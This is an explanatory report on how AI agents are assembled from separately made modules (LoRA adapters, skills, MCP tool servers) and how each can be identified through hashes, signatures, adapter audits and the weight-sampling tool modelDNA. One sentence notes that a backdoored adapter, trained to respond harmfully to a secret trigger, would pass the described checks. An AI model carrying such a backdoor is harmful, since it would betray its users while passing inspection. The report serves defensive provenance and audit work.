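# AI agents built from separately made modules, and whether each module can still be identified

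## How agents are assembled from modules, and what it means to identify one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps. It reads the request, calls other programs, reads what they return, and continues until the task is done. Whoever sets up an agent usually starts from a base model, a general language model that someone else trained, and adds parts that other people made at other times. A module is any replaceable part of an agent that someone made separately. A composite is the agent or model that results from combining modules.

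Suppose a small freight company runs an agent that fills in customs forms, built from five ordinary modules, each from a different outside publisher. The base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released. The company adds two adapters, which are small sets of trained weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) that change how the base model behaves. A university group trained one adapter on tariff codes, and a hobbyist trained the other on Portuguese business letters. A software vendor wrote the agent's skill, a folder of instructions plus a script for filling in the official PDF form. A financial data firm runs a tool server, a program on the firm's own machines that gives the agent the day's exchange rates.

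Training produces the base model, the adapters and the experts (sub-networks that stay separate inside a larger model). These modules consist of numbers, and a person learns nothing by reading them line by line. People write the skills, the plugins and most tool servers, though a tool server can have a trained model behind it. A plugin is an installable package that may bundle skills, commands and tool-server settings.

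Agents combine trained and written modules. Chen (2026), in *Beyond Weight Updates*, divides an agent into a trained model and a "harness" with five components: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill library, the memory rules and the planning procedure. Chen tried improving a coding agent by changing each part. Training the weights took roughly 800 H100 hours and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, from 31% to 52%. Editing the harness, with the weights frozen, required no GPU training and reached 48%. Doing both reached 61%. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between the two methods is small compared with the gain from either. A record of only an agent's weights therefore leaves out much of what shapes its behaviour.

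People build agents this way largely because it's cheap. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the kind of adapter now in common use, cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Everyone can use the same base model, and each owner can keep control of a part, as the data firm in the example does by never handing over its program.

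Publishers distribute modules through registries, public catalogues that anyone can download from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the large registry for models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

### Four ways of joining

The freight company can add its adapters into the base model's weights, or keep them separate and switch between them.

Adding works as follows. A language model contains many large grids of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. An adapter of the LoRA kind (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) stores two thin matrices for it: $B$, with $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, is small. Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a full-sized grid, and a constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly it counts:

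$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

During training, $W_0$ stays frozen and only $A$ and $B$ change. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

A toy case with $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ shows the arithmetic. Let

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

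Then

$$W = W_0 + 2BA = W_0 + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here the adapter uses six numbers, only three fewer than the full grid. In GPT-3, such a grid can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it uses 98,304.

To merge a second adapter, the company adds a second such grid to the result. (Merging tools also offer more elaborate rules than plain addition.) The merged grid has exactly the same shape and size as the original $W_0$, so the composite runs as fast as the base model alone, which Hu and colleagues rightly count as an advantage. For the same reason, nothing in the file marks where one part stops and another starts.

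In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) distinguish modularity, which divides up the work, from composability, which lets people recombine the parts safely because explicit contracts govern what passes between them. They argue, without experiments, that end-to-end training works against composability because it fits all of a network's computations to one another under a single objective, so a change in one place can disturb the others. An adapter is modular as long as it is a separate file on disk, but once it is merged into the weights $W$, there is no contract left to check it against.

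Routing keeps the sets of weights separate instead of adding them together. The computer can run the input through $W_0$ and $BA$ side by side and add only the outputs, so the company can switch adapters from one request to the next. Models built from experts do something similar on a finer scale. A component called the router selects which experts process each token, which is a word or part of a word.

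In the system Shekar and Krishnan (2026) describe in *Adaptive Minds*, the base model is given a name and a description for each adapter, picks one, sends it a sub-question and receives the answer before going on. With 30 adapters available, it picked a suitable one for 59 of 60 test queries, while keyword matching did so for 19. Some adapters overlapped (three dealt with mathematics), and the scoring accepted any that fitted the query. For identification, this accuracy matters less than the record of each step, which includes the adapter's name, the question it received and the answer it gave. Shekar and Krishnan point out that when weights are merged, the contributions of the individual adapters are entangled.

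The skill never touches the weights. It joins the agent as text, in the model's context, which is the body of text the model works from at a given moment. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the loading in stages:

1. When the agent starts, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request.
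2. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it opens the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and the full text enters the context.
3. SKILL.md can point to further files, and the model opens those only when it needs them.

The folder may also hold scripts. Anthropic's PDF skill includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and the model can run it without reading it. So the context may show that a script ran and what it output, but not its code.

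Text modules can also conflict, and someone then has to decide which one takes effect. In Chen's system, when two packages change the same part of the harness, the later one overrides the earlier one, which remains in its folder.

The exchange rates come from a server, a program outside the agent. The agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). As the specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes, the agent's software first sends the server a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with a list of tools, each with a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally states the inputs the tool expects. The model receives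 this list. When it selects a tool, the software sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns a result, which is also added to the model's context.

The agent receives only a description of the program, written by the program's publisher, and never the program itself. The list may change over time and differ between callers with different access rights. An agent's software can keep a copy of the list for as long as the server permits (five minutes in the specification's example), so the agent may be working from an old list.

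### Five parts of identity

If the agent starts entering wrong tariff codes, the company will want to know which module caused the errors and whether it can remove that module without rebuilding the rest. It may also have other reasons to identify the modules. The hobbyist's licence might forbid commercial use, and a reviewer who approved the skill in March will want to know whether the same skill is still running in June.

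In June 2024, it emerged that a project called Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this case among others, and complain that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills having free time.

A module's identity, in the sense that matters here, has five parts:

- its publisher: who released it;
- its content: whether it is still what the publisher released;
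- its lineage: what its maker made it from;
- its presence: whether it is in the composite at all, and in what share;
- its action: what it did.

One can know some of these and be quite ignorant of the others.

A module's publisher is often hard to identify. A skill must have a name and a description, but neither identifies who wrote it. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, calls the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. Its metadata field lets software store any extra properties, so a publisher's name could go there, but that's a convention at best. Tool servers do have names, but Model Context Protocol warns that two servers may share one and that software shouldn't rely on the name to tell them apart.

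Records of lineage are even less reliable. Hugging Face gives each model a field for its base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. More than 60% of the models document no parent, according to a count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Entries can also be wrong, which is serious for an adapter because the grid $BA$ is a correction to one particular $W_0$. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that one candidate adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the earlier Llama-3.

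There is also some disagreement about what it means for one model to be "made from" another. A developer can train a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), a practice called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), which tests for common ancestry by comparing weights, counts the student as unrelated to the teacher, however well it imitates, because it inherits no weights. This is the only workable definition for a method that compares weights, but a licensor whose terms forbid imitation would be unlikely to accept it. When two models do share weights, the method shows only that they are related, and determining which came from which requires documents.

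What it means for a module to be present depends on how it was joined to the agent. A merged adapter is present in some proportion for every token. An adapter behind a router may stay on disk for a year without receiving a query. The vendor's skill is present only as a name and a description until the model opens it, and the agent's inventory of installed skills does not record whether the model ever did.

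The freight company cares about action, and a log is the natural evidence for it. A log of tool calls has to record the server as well as the tool, since two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. A log can also show that the model opened the skill at 10:14 and entered a wrong code at 10:15, but the timestamps don't establish whether the skill caused the error.

### Hashes, signatures and pins

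Hashing is an old and reliable way to identify a module's content. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice changing even one character of the file gives a different value. If the freight company hashes the adapter it downloaded and gets the value that the university group published, it has the same file that the group hashed.

Comparing hashes takes little effort and catches mistakes that people miss. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, used Pythia, a family of open models with snapshots saved during training. Its pipeline rejected any two snapshots with the same hash. At the 2.8-billion-parameter size, this check caught a widely copied release labelled "standard" that had the same weights as the "deduped" branch, which should have been a different training run. The files had plausible sizes and loaded normally, so nothing else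 would have revealed the mistake. The hashes showed that the two releases had the same weights, but not which label was right.

A hash can also be too strict. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original and got a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The copy is the same model for most purposes, but its hash is completely different.

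A hash does not show who published a file, because anyone can compute one, including someone who has tampered with the file and wants to publish a matching value. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key vouched for the file. It links the file to a publisher if the key can be reliably traced to one.

Signing is less reliable when someone steals the key. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), a guide by Benjamin Kapner from the software company Red Hat, recommends Sigstore, a signing system that replaces the long-lived key with short-lived certificates bound to an identity and records every signature in a public log. This leaves little worth stealing, but it doesn't make the signed file safe or accurate. If the university group signs an adapter along with a mistaken statement about its base model, the signature is still valid.

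A pin is an instruction to use one exact version of a module, usually named by its hash. Without a pin, an agent may fetch whatever version the publisher currently offers. Pinning to a release tag is weaker than pinning to a hash. Kapner advises plugin makers to direct users to a tagged release instead of the main branch, which keeps changing, but warns that an attacker with enough access can move the tag to a malicious version. A hash doesn't have this weakness, because different content would have a different hash.

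*Agent skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a scheme in which a website lists its skills with a hash for each, and says adoption is at an early stage.

The company can't pin the exchange-rate server this way. It can fix the server's address in its settings, but as Kapner observes, the operator can change what the server returns without changing the plugin that points to it. The company could also hash the list of tools and watch for differences. This is worth doing, but the hash would cover only the tools' descriptions, and the program behind them could change completely while the list stayed the same.

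Merged adapters are a harder case still, even though the company had every file in its hands. Go back to the toy matrix and merge in the second adapter. Suppose its contribution is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{so that the composite is} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The company can hash the new file and use that hash to detect later tampering. But the new hash has no usable relation to the hashes of the base model and the two adapters, because those identified files that no longer exist separately within the new one. For example, the 0 in the top right corner is the sum of 1 from the base model, −2 from the first adapter and 1 from the second. It would also be 0 if the adapters had contributed −1 and 0.

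Knowing the base model doesn't resolve this. Subtracting $W_0$ leaves the sum of the two adapters' contributions, which is a rank-2 matrix. That matrix can be split into two rank-1 matrices in infinitely many ways, and each split is a possible pair of adapters.

Some publishers have tried to watermark the weights so that the mark survives the addition. Thakur and Khoury note that someone has to insert the watermark before release, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that current watermarks can become undetectable after merging or further training.

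Identifying a merged module is much easier for someone who has kept the original files. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ from the merged weights recovers $W_0$, so the company can remove an adapter exactly, up to rounding, if it knows which one it added and at what strength. When only a set of candidate parents is available, Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each one's share by regression. Both approaches need files to compare against, which a company no longer has if it deleted its adapters after merging them.

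## Merging public adapters: an audit of what they really are

Keeping the original adapter files helps only if they are labelled correctly. In *Audit Before You Merge*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Lenny Aharon, Neta Glazer and Lior Aharon checked the labels of public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the freight company's base model. They had set out to measure how much merging several adapters into a model reduces its old abilities. Two of their six candidate adapters were defective, and one of these was distorting the measurement.

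### The merge rules

The rules they compared all work on task vectors. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model (one that someone has trained further for a task) and those of its base model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

For an adapter, this is just the grid $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ from the previous section, taken over all layers and written out as one long list.

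Suppose a model has only four weights, and the tariff and letters adapters change them by

$$\tau_{\text{tariff}} = (4,\ 5,\ -1,\ 0), \qquad \tau_{\text{letters}} = (6,\ -4,\ 0,\ 1).$$

The plain sum is $(10, 1, -1, 1)$. The adapters reinforce each other at the first weight but nearly cancel at the second, where both made a large change.

Task arithmetic multiplies the sum by a scaling factor $\lambda$, which Ilharco and colleagues choose by trying values on held-out examples. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the result is $(5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$. This halves every entry, so the cancellation at the second weight remains.

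Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deal with cancellation directly, in three steps:

1. Trim each vector to its largest changes. Keeping half leaves $(4, 5, 0, 0)$ and $(6, -4, 0, 0)$.
2. Choose a sign for each weight by comparing the total positive change with the total negative change. At the second weight, 5 outweighs 4, so the sign is plus.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign. The result is $(5, 5, 0, 0)$.

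The tariff adapter's change at the second weight survives in full, and the letters adapter's change there is lost.

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining ones by $1-p$. With $p = 0.5$, one random draw might give $(8, 0, -2, 0)$ and $(0, -8, 0, 2)$, which add up to $(8, -8, -2, 2)$. The division keeps the expected size of each change $\delta$ the same:

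$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = \delta$$

Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of a fine-tuned model's changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss. They use DARE to thin out the vectors before applying another rule, hoping that sparser vectors will interfere less with each other. Without that second rule, the average over many draws is again $(10, 1, -1, 1)$, so DARE alone gives the plain sum plus noise.

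The usual explanation for why adding models together works is that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, so moving along one hardly moves the model along another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as the assumption on which addition depends. Ilharco and colleagues observed it in image classifiers, where adding pairs of task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and the best combination of all eight kept 91.2%. But near-orthogonal vectors can still clash at particular weights. The two toy vectors clash at the second weight even though their cosine similarity is only 0.08 (zero is exactly orthogonal). Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between two models, and more of them as they added models.

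All of these rules assume that the task vectors start from the same base, but nothing in the arithmetic enforces this. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have weight matrices of the same shape at this size, so a task vector made for one can be added to the other without an error message.

### Two checks and two failures

The audit consists of two checks. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must exactly match the one in use, and the adapter's total change to the weights must exceed a threshold:

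$$\left(\sum_{\ell} \lVert s\,B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F^2\right)^{1/2} > 1.0$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers and $s$ is the adapter's scaling constant. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ squares every number in a grid, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The toy adapter in the previous section changed its grid by 1, −2, 2 and −4, so its norm is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. The researchers measure the product of $B$ and $A$ because different pairs can have the same product. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes the file and its hash but has no effect on the model.

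Four adapters passed, with norms of 16.6 (mathematics), 1.7 (code), 1.6 (medicine) and 1.1 (general language). The paper also gives the beginning of each file's hash.

One of the failures was an adapter listed as a code specialist that had a norm of only 0.02. A model with this adapter behaves almost exactly like the base model, so someone who merged it with three others would in effect be merging only those three.

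The other is the Llama-3 adapter mentioned in the previous section. Its Hugging Face page describes it as compatible with Llama-3.1, but the configuration file included in the download correctly lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Comparing the two strings was enough to find the discrepancy.

Testing the adapter's behaviour would have been less reliable. The researchers gave ten short prompts to the base model with and without each adapter and compared the most likely next token. The near-zero adapter never changed it. The wrong-base adapter left it unchanged in 80% of cases, the same as the sound code adapter. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are similar enough that the model still produced coherent text with the wrong-base adapter.

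The base check therefore relies entirely on what the file declares. If a publisher enters the wrong base there, the adapter passes. In terms of the five parts of identity, the check compares the claimed lineage with what the user needs but does not verify the claim.

### What the 7.5% means

The researchers then sampled 80 public adapters from Hugging Face search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for Llama.

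The audit does not show that over 90% of public adapters are broken. Eighteen of the 80 did not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 declared a different base from the one the researchers had chosen, but an adapter for Mistral v0.2 is still a good module for someone who runs v0.2. Among the Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 of 27 failed in this way, which mostly shows that a search for Mistral adapters returns ones made for older releases, as the researchers acknowledge. Exact matching can also reject the right weights because they are listed under another name. The researchers' target string for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names a copy uploaded by NousResearch, so a strict reading of the rule would fail an adapter that declared Meta's original.

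The Llama half of the sample is more worrying. Of the 35 adapters that loaded, 20 declared the right base but only six passed, so the other 14 must have failed because their changes were too small. At most ten of those 14 are in the paper's count of near-zero adapters, so the rest presumably made small but real changes. This makes the cut-off of 1.0 more debatable than it seemed with the original candidates, where the smallest accepted adapter had a norm of 1.07 and the rejected one had a norm of 0.02.

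### What merging did to the sound adapters

After removing the defective adapters, the researchers merged the remaining four by each rule. They tested the results on GSM8K (1,319 math word problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). They also tried MagMax, which keeps only the largest change at each weight.

| Merge rule | GSM8K (% correct) | HumanEval (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No merge (base model alone) | 70.7 | 62.8 |
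| Plain sum | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| TIES, keeping half the changes | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE, dropping half the changes | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| MagMax | 68.5 | 52.4 |

The standard errors are about 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on HumanEval. DARE's results are close to those of the plain sum, as expected from the arithmetic above. Task arithmetic and TIES match the base model on GSM8K but not on HumanEval, where task arithmetic solved 11 fewer problems.

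The plain sum's loss on GSM8K may simply be the total of the adapters' individual effects, with no interference between them. Used alone, the mathematics adapter lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, the general language adapter by 5.3 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the plain sum of all four lost. However, accuracy changes needn't add up in this way, and some of these differences are within the noise.

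No adapter clearly improved GSM8K, so a merge rule could do little better than stay close to the base model. Task arithmetic at 0.5 halves every change, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of adapters partly explains its good result in the ranking. Subtracting half of the mathematics adapter while adding the others gave 67.2% on GSM8K, well above the plain sum. The adapter's maker had trained it on competition mathematics, and it scored one point higher on such problems, which is within the noise, but the label "math" was a poor guide to its effect on word problems.

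On Mistral, two of four hand-picked candidates failed the check on the base. Merging the other two gave similar results on GSM8K. The base model scored 49.8%, task arithmetic 49.2%, TIES 46.5%, the plain sum 44.7% and DARE 41.9%. The mathematics adapter alone did help in this case, scoring 52.7%, but none of the merges preserved the gain.

### One wrong adapter, twelve points

The researchers repeated the plain sum with different sets of adapters to see what the defective ones had contributed. The four sound adapters scored 61.5% on GSM8K with a newer version of the test software, instead of 60.3%, so 61.5% is the baseline for this experiment.

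| Adapters in the plain sum | GSM8K (% correct) | Change from 61.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound adapters | 61.5 | |
| The four plus the near-zero adapter | 61.2 | −0.3 |
| The four plus the wrong-base adapter | 38.1 | −23.4 |
| The four plus both defective adapters | 36.7 | −24.8 |
| Original set: both defective adapters in place of code and medicine | 49.1 | −12.4 |

(The paper's text puts the wrong-base adapter's effect at 22.2 points, which is the difference from the main table's 60.3%.)

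The original set, which the researchers would have used if they had not checked, scored 21.7 points below the unmerged model, while the sound set scored 9.2 points below it. The near-zero adapter does nothing, so the researchers attribute essentially all of the 12.4-point difference to the wrong-base adapter.

Some earlier papers report losses of more than 20 points from plain merging. Merging the original set of adapters gave a similar loss, but more than half of it disappeared when sound adapters replaced the defective ones. A researcher who didn't know that some adapters were misidentified would naturally have blamed the merging for the whole loss. Misidentified adapters may also explain part of the losses in the earlier papers, but this is a guess until someone checks those adapters.

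I would be wrong to treat version mismatch as the proven cause, however.

The wrong-base adapter also had a norm of 46, nearly three times the largest norm among the sound adapters. It was not tested on Llama-3, the base it was made for, and might do harm there too. The experiment shows which adapter did the damage, but the mismatch is only a plausible cause.

The researchers conclude that adapter quality matters more than the choice of merge rule. They base this on a comparison between the plain sum and a rule that removes from each new adapter any direction that earlier ones have already used. With sound adapters, this rule beat the plain sum by only 2 points, while replacing the defective adapters gained 11 or 12 points under either rule. But the choice of rule still matters, since task arithmetic beat the plain sum by 10 points in the main table.

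The merging experiments cover two model families of similar size. The two checks catch mislabelled and inert adapters, but an adapter with a backdoor (its maker trained it to respond harmfully to a secret trigger) would pass both. The two benchmarks also cannot reveal changes in untested behaviour.

### Recycling a thousand adapters

If most public adapters were sound and useful, a company could combine them instead of training its own. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tried combining 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. For each of 62 tasks, they used 100 labelled examples to tune how strongly each adapter counted in the merge.

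The base model averaged 46.7% across the tasks, and a simple average of 30 randomly chosen adapters raised this to 49.6%. Liu and colleagues' method of tuning the merge reached 65.2%. Training one new adapter on the same 100 examples, without reusing any public adapters, gave 65.7%. An older method, π-Tuning, reached 66.8%, but it trains a new adapter as part of the merge. Adding the separately trained adapter to Liu and colleagues' merge gave 67.5%. When they then replaced the numbers in the public adapters with random ones of similar size, they still got 67.2%.

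The public adapters seem to have helped mainly by keeping the new adapter from fitting its few examples too closely, and random numbers did that about as well. Recycling did help when Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained themselves on related tasks, and the benefit faded as they removed the most relevant ones.

Mislabelled adapters might explain part of this. Liu and colleagues removed files with the wrong shapes or invalid numbers, but *Audit Before You Merge* points out that neither filter catches an adapter for the wrong version. I doubt this is the main explanation. Choosing the adapters that scored best on the task should exclude broken ones, but it made almost no difference once the new adapter was in the merge.

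Liu and colleagues say that sparse metadata makes the causes hard to separate, and they call for standard records of training and licensing. Their result also shows that a composite can contain 30 public adapters, each with its own publisher and licence, without benefiting from what those adapters learned, since random numbers would have worked equally well.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged public fine-tuned models instead of adapters, twelve for each of four base models. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, generally by less than one point averaged over 16 benchmarks, and TIES scored close to the base. They set the scaling factor to 1, which by their formula makes task arithmetic the same as the plain sum, the rule that did so badly in the audit. Their tests also differed from the audit's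 and included neither GSM8K nor HumanEval. How well a merge rule works on one set of modules evidently doesn't predict well how it will work on another.

### Adding a skill without losing the old ones

Other researchers try to protect what a model can already do each time it gains an adapter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, stack the adapters' matrices and place a small grid $G$ between them:

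$$\Delta W = B_{\text{stack}}\, G\, A_{\text{stack}}$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix, this is the plain sum. Other values link the input side of one adapter ($A$) to the output side of another ($B$). When a new adapter arrives, the READ method freezes all the existing links. It trains links from the old adapters' input sides to the new adapter's output side, and fixes links from the new adapter's input side to the old adapters' output sides at zero. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single change to the base model's weights.

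This leaves the old terms in the sum unchanged, but the model adds the new term to them on every input, so its answers on old tasks can still change. Li and colleagues' claim that the old skills are preserved by construction is therefore true only of the terms, and the measurements are more informative. In 72 of 92 additions, the model learned enough of the new task while losing no more than 2 points on average across the old tasks and no more than 5 on any one of them. READ also beat the best of 14 other merging methods in 24 of 32 complete sequences. All eight defeats were on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model kept its old skills but often failed to learn enough of the new one.

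READ needs training data from the old tasks every time something is added, and someone who downloads finished adapters rarely has that data. *K-Merge* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need it, which selects and merges adapters as new ones arrive on devices that can store only a limited number. Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, merge each new adapter into a single running one, because keeping all the earlier adapters takes more and more memory.

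These methods save space by giving up the separate files. READ's stack of adapters takes up only 80 to 167 megabytes, compared with at least 6.4 gigabytes for the model, and a company that keeps the stack still has every adapter and the links between them. If the company keeps only the finished weights, it has to work out from those weights what the adapters were.

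## Reading the ingredients back out of merged weights

modelDNA is a free tool that estimates which models went into a merge, and in what shares, from a small sample of the merged weights. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent researchers, released it in July 2026, largely because publishers so often fail to record where a model came from.

The figure of over 60% for undocumented models comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who were mapping how Hugging Face's models are related. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Horwitz's team had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing entries. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to do the same. When someone disputes an entry, the weights may be the only other evidence.

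### The Pangu dispute

In the summer of 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter language model. Days later, an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had derived the model from its competitor Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported two pieces of evidence: a correlation of 0.927 between the models' attention weights, and a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

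Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to the technology site The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend hardware and had not continued training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse someone else's code to train a new model.

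The correlation is harder to judge. HonestAGI measured how widely the numbers in each layer's attention matrices spread (their standard deviation) and plotted the results as a curve for each model. The correlation between the two curves is 0.927. It depends only on the curves' shapes, so layers with spreads of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 would correlate perfectly with layers with spreads of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10.

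HonestAGI's own paper reports that unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure and derived models score above 0.9. By those ranges, 0.927 strongly suggests derivation, but neither the correlation nor the denial settles whether one model was derived from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with scores for other models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. HonestAGI's page has since disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy exists.

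### Sampling the weights and solving for the shares

modelDNA uses HonestAGI's curves as one of four signals. It also compares the small normalisation and bias vectors, the weights themselves at sampled positions, and the singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A formula combines these into a probability of common ancestry. At 0.90 or above the tool gives a positive verdict, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If a signal is unavailable, the formula uses the average value for unrelated models. This makes false accusations less likely, but it can also hide real descendants.

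To find the shares in a merge, the tool relies on the sampled weights:

1. It reads the index at the start of each model file, which lists every matrix with its shape and its position in the file.
2. From each large matrix it fetches 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers, about half a million in all. The matrix's role, layer and size determine the positions, and its contents have no influence on them.
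3. It looks for the mixture of candidate models whose samples come closest to the merged model's samples.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, sampling the weights at fixed positions means downloading 100 to 300 megabytes, which takes about two minutes, instead of about 15 gigabytes. Because the positions are fixed, the samples from any two models of the same shape can be compared number by number. If a merge is 70% one model and 30% another throughout, its sample combines their samples in the same proportions.

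Suppose a sample contains only two weights. The base model has (10, 10), a tariff model trained from it has (11, 10), and a letters model has (10, 12). Someone publishes a merge with (10.7, 10.6). Subtracting the base from the others gives task vectors of (1, 0) for the tariff model and (0, 2) for the letters model, and a difference of (0.7, 0.6) for the merge. Then

$$(0.7,\ 0.6) = 0.7\,(1,\ 0) + 0.3\,(0,\ 2),$$

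so the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, with nothing left for the base.

In general, let $y$ be the merged model's sample, $x_0$ the base's sample and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the samples of the other candidates. If the shares $\alpha_i$ add up to one, the mixture $y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ becomes

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i\,(x_i - x_0).$$

The tool calculates the shares by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. The residual is whatever remains unexplained.

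The fit needs the constraint that the shares sum to 1. Without it, 0.96 of the base plus 0.1 of the tariff model, which add up to 1.06, also gives exactly (10.7, 10.6) with no letters model. A real sample has far more numbers than there are candidates, so there is normally one best fit even without the constraint, but that fit is unreliable because the candidates are so similar. The three toy models have cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, as Bin Adil and Aamir report for real fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting the base leaves the task vectors, which usually point in quite different directions, so the fit can separate their contributions.

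Shares can be negative, so they can't always be read as percentages. If someone adds both task vectors to the base in full, the merge is (11, 12), and the shares are 1 for the tariff model, 1 for the letters model and −1 for the base, which still add up to one. The freight company's composite would have these shares if the company added both adapters at full strength.

Now suppose the letters model is missing from the candidate list. The closest match is 0.7 of the tariff model and 0.3 of the base, or (10.7, 10). The fit has wrongly assigned the letters model's 0.3 to the base, leaving a residual of 0.6. The shares look plausible, and only the residual shows that something is missing.

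modelDNA therefore also measures how much a mixture improves on the best single candidate. In the toy case the tariff model alone is at a distance of 0.67 from the merge. The correct mixture reduces the distance to zero, while the mixture without the letters model reduces it only to 0.6, an improvement of about 11%. The tool calls a model a merge only if the improvement is at least 30%. It needs a threshold this high because an ordinary fine-tune of one candidate can score around 25%: adding an irrelevant second candidate always improves the fit a little.

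All this assumes that a merge is a weighted average. Task arithmetic produces one exactly. Slerp is a popular rule that interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Its result is very nearly a weighted average, because the angle between two fine-tunes of one base is tiny. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that DARE and TIES also preserve the shares on average, and that the deviations appear as residual. For DARE, this follows from how it rescales the changes it keeps.

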